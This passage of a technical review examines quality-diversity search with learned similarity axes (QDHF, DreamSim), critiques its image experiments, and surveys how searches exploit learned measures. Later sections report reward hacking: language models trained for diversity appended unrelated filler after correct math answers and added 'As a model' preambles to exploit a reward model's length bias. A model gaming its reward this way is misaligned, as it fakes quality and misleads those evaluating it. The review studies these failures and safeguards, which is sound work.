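DreamSim also relies more on an image's foreground than on its background. When Fu and colleagues replaced parts of the test images with random noise, losing the foreground changed the model's choices more than losing the background. Mirroring the reference image had relatively little effect. Fitting the networks to NIGHTS made them worse at predicting answers in THINGS, a dataset in which people compare objects from different categories and tend to judge by what the objects are. For castles, DreamSim should therefore respond to the building's shape and color, but it may give little weight to a landscape that a viewer cares about.

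Fu and colleagues add that NIGHTS consists largely of pictures of objects. They left out categories such as "man" and "baby" because the generator tended to deform people, and they consider images containing people to be outside the model's domain. Ding and colleagues nevertheless used prompts such as "an image of a person playing guitar."

### Searching through the starting noise

Ding and colleagues generated images with the base version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which starts with an array of random numbers and removes noise from it in steps, guided by the prompt. If the prompt and all other settings stay the same, the starting array determines the image, so they treated the array as the solution. It has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, and a mutation adds a small random amount to each.

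Quality was the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches the prompt. The descriptor consisted of two weighted sums of CLIP features, fitted to DreamSim's outputs. The archive was a 20-by-20 grid.

The main baseline, best-of-n, generates 2,000 images from random arrays and keeps the 400 with the highest CLIP scores. To add variety, a second version, best-of-n+, draws 100 random arrays before each image and uses the one farthest from the previous array.

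The researchers tested 100 prompts with a single concept, such as "an image of a cat on the sofa," and 100 prompts that combine two objects, such as "a red boat and a blue car." They measured diversity as the average DreamSim distance between pairs of images in a set.

| Prompts | Method | CLIP score | Mean DreamSim distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single concept | Best-of-n | 67.64 | 0.405 |
| Single concept | Best-of-n+ | 67.87 | 0.412 |
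| Single concept | QDHF | 68.47 | 0.517 |
| Two objects | Best-of-n | 71.58 | 0.410 |
| Two objects | QDHF | 71.77 | 0.543 |

QDHF's images matched the prompts about as well as the baseline's, and on single-concept prompts they were 28% farther apart. The distances also varied more within QDHF's sets, with a standard deviation of 0.153 compared with 0.102 for best-of-n+. (For best-of-n, the paper gives 0.98, which must be a misprint. Cosine distances can't exceed 2, so with a mean of 0.405 their standard deviation can't be above 0.80. The intended figure is probably 0.098.)

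The gain in distance is weak evidence of diversity that people would notice, because DreamSim both measured the distance and supplied the similarity judgments used to fit the axes. If DreamSim gives too much weight to an object's color, the fitted axes would spread the archive across many colors, and the same error would raise the mean distance. A search may even find images that a similarity model gets completely wrong. Measuring the distance with a model not used in the search would have helped, but human judgments are a better check.

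### What people saw in the results

For each single-concept prompt, Ding and colleagues asked 50 people on Mechanical Turk to compare a 4 by 4 grid of best-of-n images with a 4 by 4 grid of QDHF images. The raters did not know which method had produced which grid. They chose the grid they preferred and the grid they found more diverse. For the two-object prompts, the grids were 3 by 3 and raters chose the one that matched the prompt most accurately.

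| Question | Best-of-n | QDHF | Could not determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which set is more diverse? | 24.8% | 66.7% | 8.6% |
| Which set do you prefer? | 31.9% | 58.4% | 9.7% |
| Which set is more accurate? (two objects) | 40.6% | 52.8% | 6.4% |

This is the best evidence so far that learned axes can lead to differences people notice. Raters found QDHF's set more diverse nearly three times as often as the baseline's, so the higher DreamSim distances weren't just a product of the model's errors. Still, people found the baseline's set more diverse in a quarter of the answers.

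Each question received 5,000 answers, from 50 raters for each of 100 prompts. All 50 raters for a prompt judged the same two grids, so these are not 5,000 independent tests. How far the result extends to other prompts depends mainly on how much it varied across the 100, but the paper does not report results by prompt or a margin of error.

The raters also had little reason to look closely. They earned 1 cent per prompt, the same as NIGHTS workers earned for comparing three images, but had to look at 32 images and answer two questions. At $10 an hour, 1 cent pays for 3.6 seconds. Ding and colleagues accepted only workers with approval rates above 95% on earlier tasks, but they don't mention trick questions like those that a fifth of the participants in NIGHTS failed. If careless raters clicked at random, and the two sets appeared equally often on each side, their answers would have pulled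 the results toward an even split. QDHF's true advantage could then be larger than the table shows.

Two-object prompts test a known weakness of image generators. When Stable Diffusion is given the prompt "a brown car and a red clock," the red may spread to the car. CLIP scores barely reflect this problem, since they are high even for sets with the wrong colors. Varying the images can still produce a correct one by chance. Suppose each image has a 10% chance of being right. The chance that at least one of the nine images in a grid is right is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%, if they are independent attempts, but it stays close to 10% if they are near copies. A varied set can therefore be more useful without a higher average accuracy, as long as someone picks out the correct image. It is unclear whether raters judged a set by its best image or by how many were right.

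### Is the difference due to the search?

The researchers generated and selected the images in the two grids differently. In Ding and colleagues' printed examples, the baseline grid shows the random images with the highest CLIP scores, while the QDHF grid shows an even sample of the archive. If the raters' grids followed the same rule, the raters saw the top 16 of the baseline's 2,000 images, or 0.8%.

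The highest-scoring images may well resemble one another. For the prompt "a castle," the 16 best matches might all be gray castles on hills, even if the other 1,984 images include ruins, palaces and a sandcastle. An even sample of an archive, by contrast, is spread along the axes by design. The comparison is reasonable for choosing between two complete procedures, but it can't separate the effect of the search from the effect of the selection.

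We could separate them by sorting the baseline's 2,000 random images into the same archive, keeping the best image in each cell, and showing raters an even sample of those. If raters still found QDHF's set more diverse, the search must have found kinds of images that random generation rarely produces. If the difference disappeared, users could skip the search and sort randomly generated images along the learned axes.

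Best-of-n+ is a poor test of whether the generator has a strong bias toward similar images, because it adds very little variety to the starting arrays. In a space with 16,384 dimensions, random arrays are all almost equally far apart. If the numbers are uniform between 0 and 1, as the paper states, choosing the farthest of 100 arrays increases the distance from the previous one by only about 1%. Ding and colleagues conclude from the failure of best-of-n+ that the generator has this bias. It may, but such a small increase would hardly reveal it.

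The uniform distribution is a concern because Stable Diffusion trains on Gaussian noise, whose values follow a bell curve around zero, according to diffusiongym's *Tutorial*, the guide to a software library for diffusion models. Numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 average 0.5, so any two such arrays share a large common component. The cosine of the angle between them is about 0.75, whereas for two arrays of Gaussian noise it is close to 0. If the baseline did start from uniform noise, its images may have been more alike than those an ordinary user would get. The paper may instead describe the distribution incorrectly, and it does not state how QDHF's own first arrays were drawn.

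The image counts are also inconsistent. The paper describes 200 iterations with 5 images each, which makes 1,000, but it also gives QDHF's total as 2,000, the same as the baseline's. Some of the difference could be random images generated before the search began. If QDHF generated only 1,000 images, the baseline had twice as many to choose from, and QDHF's CLIP score is more impressive than it looks. Someone would have to check the program code to find out which number is right.

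The image experiment lacks the most important comparison for learned axes. Ding and colleagues compared QDHF with AURORA and QDHF-Base on the arm and in the maze, but for images they compared it only with random generation. MAP-Elites might also have produced a more varied set than random generation with axes from principal component analysis of the CLIP features, or even with two random weighted sums of those features. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference that raters saw came from the similarity judgments and how much came from using a quality-diversity search.

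### Diversity that people see but do not want

For the prompt "a photo of an astronaut riding a horse on mars," most raters found QDHF's images more diverse, but more than half preferred the baseline's. Ding and colleagues report feedback suggesting that people sometimes prefer less diverse images that focus more on the content. They leave open how diversity relates to preference.

The axes produced variety that people noticed, but similarity judgments don't measure whether a difference is welcome. A judge who says that two images of astronauts look different may consider one of them a failure, for instance because the horse is a speck on the horizon. Only the quality function could penalize that image, and a distant horse may match the prompt well enough to get a good CLIP score.

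Ding and colleagues write that most users found QDHF's images more diverse and that a majority of them also preferred having such diversity. The second claim is uncertain because the published percentages don't show how many responses gave QDHF both answers. Users found QDHF's set more diverse in 66.7% of responses and preferred it in 58.4%. At least 8.3% of responses therefore found it more diverse without preferring it, and the true share could be much larger, since as few as about 25% may have given QDHF both answers. A table of preferences among the people who saw more diversity would settle this.

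The word "prefer" is also vague when it applies to a set. Suppose ten people each need one castle picture, and six want a ruin while four want a palace. A grid of 16 ruins gives the six many pictures to choose from but has nothing for the other four. A grid of eight ruins and eight palaces has something for everyone, but each person can use only half of it. If they vote for the more appealing grid, the ruins may win 6 to 4, although the mixed grid meets more people's needs. Asking each person to choose a picture for a stated purpose would measure the benefit of variety more directly than asking which grid they like.

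The prompt "an image of urban downtown" had a different problem. QDHF generated scenes by day and by night, but Ding and colleagues found little apparent diversity among them. They suggest that the most likely reason is that DreamSim does not generalize well to different appearances of cityscapes, and they propose collecting more varied human feedback to improve the judge. Their explanation fits Fu and colleagues' finding that DreamSim relies on the foreground more than the background, since a street full of buildings has no obvious foreground object. A better similarity judge would not have helped with the astronauts, because people had already agreed that those images were different.

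### Other computed judges, and newer generators

Relying on a computed measure of similarity is risky for other kinds of content besides photographs. In *Not All the Same*, Berns and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge triplets of levels from two video games whose levels are made of small square tiles. They built maps of perceived similarity from the answers and compared 12 computed measures with those maps. A similar study of QDHF could ask people about triplets from a finished image archive and check whether the distances on the learned axes agree with their answers. This would test the axes themselves, whereas the Mechanical Turk study tested only the overall impression of a grid.

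For text, *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* reports reasonable agreement between people's evaluations of creative writing and those of the language models that guided the search. The models rated texts on qualities the researchers had named in advance. It is easier to check with people whether a model recognizes a named quality than whether two unnamed axes capture everything they notice.

NIGHTS remains a standard source of human similarity labels for images. *DiffSim* (2024), which derives a similarity measure from image generators, uses the 2,120 NIGHTS test triplets. It also uses 937 triplets from Dreambench++, in which people rated how closely generated images resemble an original. *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) trains on 1,000 NIGHTS triplets and evaluates on 135 questions from another test, BLINK. The BLINK questions come from the same underlying source, so the researchers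 first had to remove near-duplicates. The wide use of NIGHTS makes results easier to compare, but a new judge can score well on it and still misjudge images unlike the Stable Diffusion 1.4 images it contains.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 was released in December 2022, and image generators have since become much better at giving each object in a prompt the right color. QDHF's advantage on two-object prompts may therefore be smaller today, because there are fewer errors to avoid by generating varied images. Its advantage in diversity could have shrunk or grown, depending on how varied a new generator's images already are. We know of no one who has repeated the experiment with a newer model. More recent image searches, such as Hedayatian and Nikolaidis's detective portraits and Tjanaka and colleagues' hikers, used named axes or example photographs instead of similarity judgments.

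## How a search can exploit learned axes

MAP-Elites does not check whether a descriptor is correct. If an offspring's descriptor maps to an empty cell, the algorithm stores the offspring there regardless of its fitness. Descriptor errors therefore do the most damage where the archive is still empty.

### Empty cells offer no competition

Suppose the learned axes put a smudged picture of a ruin, with quality 2, in the wrong cell. If that cell already holds an aerial view with quality 7, the algorithm discards the smudged picture and the error does no harm. If the cell is empty, the smudged picture becomes its elite and stays until a better picture is placed there. If no real castle can have a descriptor in that cell, only another misplaced picture can replace it.

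A learned grid can have many cells that no real solution can reach. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees may be enough to make half the cells unreachable. Suppose an archive has 400 cells, 100 of them unreachable. The search has filled 240 of the 300 reachable cells and, for simplicity, finds no real solutions for the remaining 60. The descriptor misplaces 0.5% of new candidates, each into one of the 100 unreachable cells at random. Each misplaced candidate has a 0.99 probability of missing a given unreachable cell, so m of them fill 100 × (1 − 0.99^m) cells on average.

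| New candidates | Misplaced | Unreachable cells filled | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| 2,000 | 10 | about 10 | 62% |
| 20,000 | 100 | about 63 | 76% |
| 200,000 | 1,000 | practically all 100 | 85% |

Coverage rises by 25 percentage points while the real variety stays the same. If the real elites have an average quality of 7 and the misplaced ones 5, the QD score also rises, from 1,680 to 2,180. Running a search for longer normally improves an archive, but once the search has filled every reachable cell, any further rise in coverage comes from errors. QDHF's image search made at most 2,000 images per prompt, which limits the damage in this example, but its arm search made 100,000 solutions.

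The constant rate of 0.5% may be too low, because exploits also have offspring. MAP-Elites picks parents at random from the filled cells, and a mutated copy of a misplaced picture may well inherit whatever caused the descriptor's error. Suppose half of an exploit's offspring also land in unreachable cells. With 10 exploits among 250 elites, 2.5% of all offspring would be misplaced, five times the original rate. If the rate stayed at 2.5%, the next 2,000 candidates would raise the number of filled unreachable cells from 10 to about 46, compared with about 19 at the original rate. But the rate would keep rising, because each new exploit can become a parent too.

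Exploits can also remove real alternatives from the archive. If a faint background texture shifts the descriptor, a textured copy of the best ruin (quality 9) can land in the same cell as the aerial view (quality 7) and replace it. The archive then holds the same ruin twice and no aerial view. Coverage stays the same and the QD score rises by 2.

A search for a single best solution is less exposed to small errors than MAP-Elites, because an error changes the result only if it makes a solution score higher than the best real one. MAP-Elites compares solutions only within each cell, and it keeps any solution that lands in an empty cell.

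### Three ways for variety to be false

A learned descriptor assigns a value to every solution, including solutions unlike any the judges saw, and those values can be wrong. Suppose an axis fitted to castles gives high values to broken outlines because the ruins shown to the judges had them. A picture of jagged colored stripes might then land at the ruined end of the axis. People would not call it a ruin, but the judges were never asked about pictures like it, so the axis was fitted without answers that could correct the error.

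Solutions can also look different but work the same way. If people compare clips of a six-legged robot by how its body sways, a search along the resulting axes could return gaits that lean, bob and twist but all push off with the same front leg. Every gait in the archive would then fail if that leg broke. This can happen even if the judges make no mistakes and the axes match their answers perfectly, because the clips don't show what matters for recovering from damage.

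A difference can be real but trivial. If three pictures show the same castle with a red flag, a slightly darker red flag and a blue flag, the judge has to judge similarity by the flags. QDHF's hinge loss then requires a gap of at least m between the two distances, the same as when the choice is between a ruin and a palace. Enough questions like this will give flag color a large share of the descriptor space, and the search can fill that share with castles that differ only in flag color.

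High accuracy on set-aside answers does not rule out any of these problems. The set-aside questions do not cover unfamiliar solutions, and the answers themselves are misleading when it comes to appearance and trivial differences.

### Images that fool a classifier

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed that MAP-Elites can fill an archive with images that a neural network misclassifies. The network was AlexNet, an image classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, such as starfish and baseball. Each class had its own cell in the archive, and quality was the network's confidence that an image belonged to the class. The algorithm mutated an image, ran it through the network, and stored it as the new elite in every class where its confidence score exceeded the previous best.

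The researchers had hoped for recognizable pictures. They represented images in two ways. In the direct version, each pixel could mutate separately. In the indirect version, a small network computed each pixel's color from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repeated patterns.

The direct version reached a median confidence of only 21.6% across the classes after 20,000 generations, but for 45 classes it found images that looked like static and that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. The indirect version reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs. Most of its images were bold patterns that a person would not connect with the class without seeing the label. A smaller network that classifies handwritten digits was even easier to fool, giving unrecognizable images confidence scores of 99.99% within 50 generations.

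Once people knew the label, they could often see which features had led to it. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. To score well, an image needed only the features that distinguish its class from the other 999. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a classifier divides up the whole space of possible images, including vast regions that contain no photographs. An image deep inside the starfish region can get a high score even though it is nothing like the training examples.

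The archive contained more visual variety than the researchers expected, and it would have pleased someone who wanted 1,000 different patterns. But the axes were supposed to represent things like starfish, baseballs and lizards, and by that standard most of the cells held nothing of value.

Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the networks with the fooling images in a class of their own, which resembles QDHF's refitting. This didn't help the digit network. After 15 rounds, when fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, evolution still found new ones that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. For the photograph network, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures made with the same indirect method into the new class. It had partly learned to detect the method's style, so a search that relied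 on it would also reject good pictures.

Averaging three networks with different designs gave only partial protection. After 4,000 generations, evolution had found images that the three networks together rated at 90% confidence or more for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

The same three researchers also saw promise in this approach. Some of the evolved images did resemble their class, and a selective art competition accepted a group of them. In a companion paper they proposed the Innovation Engine, in which a trained network recognizes interesting differences between solutions, so the search looks for new types of image instead of new arrangements of pixels. They said their first results suggested that such searches could eventually produce endless interesting solutions, but listed many technical problems still to solve. Researchers later used the idea to evolve recognizable objects for 3D printing.

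Both results come from combining an evolutionary search with a trained network's judgment, so a full archive could mean either one. Someone has to look at its contents to find out which.

The fooling experiment differs from QDHF in several ways. It used AlexNet, an old network whose scores came from class labels, not from similarity judgments. Its search also rewarded ever higher confidence, which pushed images deep into each class's region, whereas QDHF only needs an image to land in a cell. QDHF's pictures come from an image generator, which rarely produces static. This is only a partial safeguard, because a search can feed a generator unusual inputs, as MAP-Elites did in the hiker task. QDHF also mutates its starting arrays repeatedly, which could carry them out of the usual range.

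### A language model that scores both axes and quality

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (QDAIF) offers more recent evidence, with people checking the results. It describes a MAP-Elites search over short texts, such as opinions about eating vegetables and stories about a spy and a politician. The program makes each new text by prompting a language model with a few existing ones. A second language model places the text on an axis that the researchers have named. For example, it answers whether an opinion is "positive" or "negative," and the probabilities of the two answers determine the position. The program measures quality by asking whether the text is a good example of what was requested and taking the probability of "yes."

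The researchers divided each axis into 20 intervals, narrower toward the ends, because readers did not perceive equal steps in the model's score as equal changes in the text. With equal intervals, some neighboring cells would have held texts that people could barely tell apart.

Six raters, all co-authors or their colleagues, read the texts without knowing which method had produced them. Two raters gave each text a quality score from 1 to 5 and placed it in one of three categories, such as romance, horror or neither, for 280 ratings in all. The model's category matched a rater's 73% of the time, as often as two raters matched each other. When both raters agreed, the model matched them 82% of the time, and when they agreed on a category other than "neither," it matched them 95% of the time.

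This is fairly good evidence that the search did not exploit the axes on a large scale. The texts came from finished archives and from cells spread along each axis, which is where misplaced texts would have shown up. But raters could check each text against the axis's name, such as "horror," which they could not do with unnamed axes like QDHF's.

The quality score was less reliable. Human ratings rose with the model's score over most of its range, but the two were no longer correlated among texts scored between 0.995 and 1, and people may have slightly preferred texts with lower scores. The researchers suspect that the search had found phrases that raise the model's score without making the text better for readers.

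QDAIF's lead over one simpler method also shrank when people judged the texts. Measured by the model's own scores, QDAIF had a significantly higher QD score than all four baselines on opinions and stories. When the QD score was computed from human ratings and categories, QDAIF averaged 0.772, while a baseline that reused the same three example texts in every prompt averaged 0.767. That baseline also received higher quality ratings, 4.13 compared with 3.90. Some of the shrinkage is due to the coarser human measure, since five texts in three categories cannot show variety across 20 cells. The rest could come from improvements that appear only in the model's scores.

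An alternative version of the search computed its axes in a way closer to QDHF's. It turned each text into a list of numbers (an embedding) and placed the text by its distance from phrases such as "This is a positive opinion." It measured quality by how close the text was to "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods." The highest-scoring texts ended up very similar to that sentence. Across four setups, people gave this version average quality ratings of 1.3 to 2.3, compared with 1.7 to 4.3 for the version that used a language model as the judge. Each average covers only five texts, but the low ratings are easy to explain, because copying the sentence is the surest way to get a high score.

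An axis could distort the stories even when they were scored correctly on it. When the axis ran from a heroic spy to a heroic politician, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters dealt with each other. The stories did differ along the axis, but a writer would have wanted more from the alternatives.

### Small changes that fool DreamSim

In QDHF's image experiment, the similarity answers came from DreamSim. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tiny changes to a picture could reverse such answers. The test used triplets from DreamSim's NIGHTS dataset and altered only the reference image. An attack used the network's gradients to find the change that would most disrupt the answer, within a limit on the change's total size. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which each measure's answer still matched people's.

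| Measure | No change | Size 0.5 | Size 1.0 | Size 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93.9% | 29.9% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| DINO | 94.5% | 81.9% | 59.0% | 19.3% |
| DreamSim, full version | 96.2% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 0.9% |
| LipSim | 85.6% | 82.9% | 79.8% | 72.2% |

The size of a change to an image is the square root of the summed squared changes to all its pixel values. In a 224 by 224 pixel image with values from 0 to 1, a change of size 2.0, spread evenly, shifts each value by about 1.3 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Nobody would notice this, but the full version of DreamSim then gives the wrong answer more than 99% of the time. The DINO-only version, which Ding and colleagues used, withstands small changes better but also fails at 2.0.

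In another test, the researchers made an invisible change of size 1.0 to each of 500 photographs and measured the DreamSim distance between the original and the altered copy. The average distance was about 0.6, compared with 0 for identical images. The different images in QDHF's sets were, on average, slightly closer together than these near-identical pairs. The two experiments used different versions of DreamSim, so the numbers are not on exactly the same scale. Still, an invisible change can produce a distance as large as those that QDHF's evaluation counted as high diversity.

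In response, Ghazanfari and colleagues built LipSim, a measure that guarantees that altering one picture cannot change its distance to another by more than the size of the alteration. The guarantee reduces agreement with human judgments on unaltered pictures by about 10 percentage points.

These tests show that the errors exist, but MAP-Elites is much less likely than a gradient attack to find them. QDHF mutates 16,384 numbers at random. If the descriptor responded linearly to those numbers, a random change would typically have about 1/128 (one over the square root of 16,384) of the effect of the most harmful change of the same size. The image generator then turns these numbers into pixels, and it may be unable to produce the precise alterations that an attack requires. But the search keeps the random changes that reach new cells and builds on them, and the fooling images show that evolution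 can find a network's errors without gradients.

QDHF also does not use DreamSim directly as its descriptor. An image that fools DreamSim during a round of questions makes an answer wrong, and many wrong answers distort the axes. Afterward, an image has to shift the CLIP features that the axes add up in order to reach a false cell. In these tests, the CLIP version was the most fragile of the four at size 0.5.

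### A correct answer followed by filler

In language-model training, one diversity measure led to worthless variety. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes training models to give good responses that differ in meaning. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and another network turns each response into an embedding. The diversity reward is based on the determinant of the matrix of similarities between the embeddings. For two responses with cosine similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so it rises from about 0.1 at s = 0.95 to 0.75 at s = 0.5. Training adjusts the model's weights to increase the combined reward for quality and diversity.

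On school mathematics problems, the quality reward initially depended only on the final answer. The model learned to give the correct answer and then keep writing. In one published example, it correctly worked out that Gretchen has 110 coins, then went on to an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5. The extra text lowered the similarity between responses without reducing the quality reward.

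The researchers tried to stop this by multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between the response and the prompt, so off-topic text would get a lower reward. The model then wrote filler that was superficially on topic. When asked how many hours Bobby spends on lunch and breaks in five days, it correctly answered 5, then invented and solved a problem about walking Bobby's dog. The filler disappeared when a reward model judged the quality of the whole response.

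Unlike MAP-Elites, this optimizer has no archive or empty cells, and it changes one model's weights instead of a collection of solutions. Its embeddings were also not fitted to judgments about these responses. But the same cause applies in any search for quality and diversity. The search can exploit anything that affects the diversity measure without affecting the quality measure.

QDHF's image search leaves a lot of room for exploits, because its quality score will do little to keep them out. The score is the cosine between an image's CLIP features and the prompt's. An image's 512 features can change in 512 independent directions, but for small changes only one of those directions affects the cosine. The learned axes can respond to the other 511. They have to be able to, because real alternatives must also differ from each other without matching the prompt any less well.

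### Whether it has happened in QDHF or DivHF

We know of no study that documents exploitation in QDHF or DivHF. The published experiments were not designed to detect it, and several of their results would look much the same whether or not it occurred.

In the tests with oracles, an exploit would be a solution that gets its own learned cell although its true cell already has an elite. Such solutions take up room in the final archive without adding true coverage. QDHF's final archives covered fewer true cells than the search had found, especially in the maze, but mismatched cell boundaries and a rotated grid produce the same kind of loss. Wang and colleagues never refitted DivHF's axes, so the axes could easily have misplaced new kinds of movement. DivHF scored well below the true axes, but ordinary inaccuracy could explain that gap just as well as exploits could.

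Ding and colleagues saw little diversity in the downtown scenes, which come closest among the image results to the description of an exploit. However, they did not examine how the images had reached their cells.

People found QDHF's sets more diverse than the baseline's in two-thirds of their answers, which would be unlikely if most of its images had been smudges or near copies. But they saw only 16 images from each archive, and a user who relied on coverage to judge the other cells could miss such images. The risk is also likely to grow in longer searches, particularly because QDHF freezes its axes for the second half of the run.

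### Hand-written axes have loopholes too

A defender of learned axes can reply that a search can also exploit axes defined by formulas. A walking robot could fill many foot-contact cells by lying on its back and twitching its legs against the ground at different rates. Each behavior would be assigned to the correct cell, even though the robot never walked. If quality is speed, those cells would still count toward coverage, because an empty cell accepts a solution with zero speed.

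The reply is right about trivial differences and solutions that work the same way, since a formula can reward both, but it is weaker for unfamiliar solutions. The share of time a foot spends on the ground is a measurement, so it stays correct for a gait nobody has seen before. A fitted axis only estimates what a judge would say, and the estimate can be wrong by any amount far from the training examples. An engineer can also read the formula, notice that it permits twitching, and add a rule that the robot must stay upright, whereas nobody can find a loophole by reading a fitted axis's 1,024 weights on CLIP features.

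Hand-written axes are safer when they can measure something meaningful, as they can for robots, whose movements a simulator measures exactly. The classes in the fooling experiment had names, but a network had to recognize them, and it still made errors. For pictures of castles, a formula simple enough to trust, such as the share of red pixels, would let the search fill a whole row of cells by recoloring one picture. Similarity judgments would at least record that people consider those pictures alike. For images, a formula certainly misses most of what people care about, while fitted axes may fail in ways nobody has yet measured.

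## Limiting exploitation and checking a finished archive

As far as we know, nobody has tested safeguards against exploits in QDHF or DivHF. Most of the evidence about them comes from language models, where training also optimizes for quality and diversity at once.

### New judgments on late elites

QDHF collects its last judgments halfway through a run and draws its triplets from the whole archive. Random draws find exploits slowly. If 10 of 250 elites are exploits, only about 12% of random triplets contain one, and a person can recognize a near copy only if the triplet also includes something it resembles.

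Building questions around cells that the search has just filled, or that lie far from the rest, would be more efficient. If the program saves every elite's parent, it can show a judge the new elite, its parent, and an elite from a cell next to the new one. For example, the new elite might be a copy of a ruin with a faint texture added, which the axes have placed beside a palace. The judge would pair the two ruins, contradicting the axes, and the next refit would move the copy back toward its parent.

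NIGHTS workers needed 3 seconds per question, so 500 such answers would take about 25 minutes and cost $5. Some triplets should still be random, because axes fitted mostly to odd solutions may describe ordinary ones less well.

Refitting clearly helped on the robotic arm, but no experiment has compared random questions with targeted ones. The fooling-image experiments are a reason for caution, since 15 rounds of retraining did not protect the digit network. Each round corrects only the errors the search has already found, so the run should end soon after the last refit.

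Triplets also can't expose every exploit. A judge who sees two castles and a smudge will say the castles are more alike, which confirms that the smudge belongs in a distant cell. The search needs a quality requirement to keep the smudge out of the archive.

### Credit for diversity only above a threshold

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains language models on mathematics problems with a method called DIVER. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. DIVER adds a reward for differing from the other seven solutions. One version of this reward measures differences in wording, and another measures the share of a solution's formulas that appear in none of the others.

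The researchers tried giving the diversity reward to all solutions, only to wrong ones, and only to correct ones. In the first two cases, the solutions became far longer and test accuracy dropped sharply. Adding a length penalty when rewarding all solutions stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor. Rewarding diversity only in correct solutions avoided both problems. With this rule, DIVER averaged 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for similar training without a diversity reward.

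The way training compares solutions helps explain the failure. It subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If all eight solutions are wrong, their rewards differ only in diversity, and the division magnifies even tiny differences. When only correct solutions can earn the diversity reward, all eight wrong solutions get zero and the problem has no effect on the model.

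Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that their diversity reward leaves the set of optimal strategies unchanged. But under their formula, a finished solution's extra reward grows with its diversity, so the more diverse of two equally long correct solutions earns more. The experiment is better evidence for the threshold than the proof.

Open-ended requests have no correct answer to serve as a threshold. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces a method, MoDA, that sets one for each prompt. Before training, the original model writes five responses, and a reward model (a network that predicts how much people would like a response) scores them. The threshold is

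lowest score + α × (highest score − average score),

where α is a constant. If the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 3.5. During training, the model writes six responses at a time. A response that reaches the threshold earns a diversity reward based on its distance to the most similar of the other five. MoDA also penalizes excessive length, switching languages and formatting faults.

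With a diversity reward alone, the model gave the most varied responses, but its accuracy collapsed when it was set to respond diversely. The full method raised the average distance between responses to held-out prompts from 0.132 to 0.482 and accuracy on seven general benchmarks from 62.9% to 73.2%.

The threshold did not always preserve quality, though. In the example above, it is below the original model's average score of 5, so responses can get worse and still qualify. When the model reasoned before responding, the distance between its responses on one benchmark rose from 0.258 to 0.800, while their quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Another model exploited the reward model's bias toward long responses by adding preambles such as "As a model." Removing the preambles raised its quality score from 2.74 to 3.30, still below the 4.14 it scored before training.

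In an archive, the equivalent rule would reject any solution below a minimum quality, even if its cell is empty. We can't expect effects of the same size, because a language model that learns an exploit may repeat it on every prompt, whereas an archive might hold only a few exploits. But the cause is similar, since a smudge in an empty cell has as little competition as a rambling wrong solution when the other seven are also wrong.

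The rule can discard useful solutions. In the first example of a two-legged robot, requiring a speed of at least 2 would remove two of the five elites, and one of those slow gaits might be the only one that works after an injury. Poor solutions can also be ancestors of good ones. A search could keep poor solutions in a separate archive as parents, and count and display only those above the threshold, but exploits would then continue to produce offspring.

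For images, the threshold should depend on the prompt, because some prompts give higher CLIP scores than others. Scoring a batch of random images for the same prompt would provide a starting point, as the five responses do in MoDA. However, no quality threshold will remove near copies, because a textured copy of the best ruin is as good a picture as the original.

### A judge that the search never used

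The measure of diversity also needs an outside check. In *DivRL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to make new pictures of a given subject, such as a particular bicycle or stork, and rewarded pictures whose layout differed from the reference picture's. The generator first raised this reward by producing fine textures, which the researchers suppressed by measuring layout on a coarser grid. With the diversity reward alone, it also produced pictures that no longer showed the same subject, so they added a second training stage that penalized pictures whose resemblance to the subject fell below a threshold.

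The researchers also evaluated the results with two measures they had not used in training. One applied the same layout comparison to DINO features. The other measured how much the subject's outline overlapped with its outline in the reference picture, so a lower number means more variety.

| | Diversity, measure used in training | Diversity, DINO features | Overlap of outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
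| Original generator | 0.659 | 0.433 | 0.694 |
| Diversity reward alone | 0.704 | 0.489 | 0.634 |
| With the resemblance threshold | 0.689 | 0.453 | 0.694 |

The version with the threshold kept two-thirds of the gain in diversity on the measure used in training, but about a third when measured with DINO features. The outlines overlapped as much as before training. Someone who looked only at the training measure would overestimate the method's success.

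For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to judge whether two text responses differ enough to matter, which triplets don't establish. They count two responses as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names are equivalent. They labeled 1,100 pairs this way, trained the classifier on 1,000 and tested it on the other 100.

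The main text reports that the classifier matched the human labels on 79% of the test pairs, but an appendix gives 71%. With only 100 pairs, either figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points. The paper does not report how often two people agree on these labels, so we can't tell how much the classifier could improve.

NoveltyBench scores a language model by taking ten responses to the same prompt, grouping the equivalent ones and counting the groups. The count doesn't measure quality. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74 distinct responses, while the much larger Llama 3.1 405B averaged 3.20. On a second score, which gives no credit for repeats and weights the rest by quality, the larger model scored 3.39 and the smaller one 2.81.

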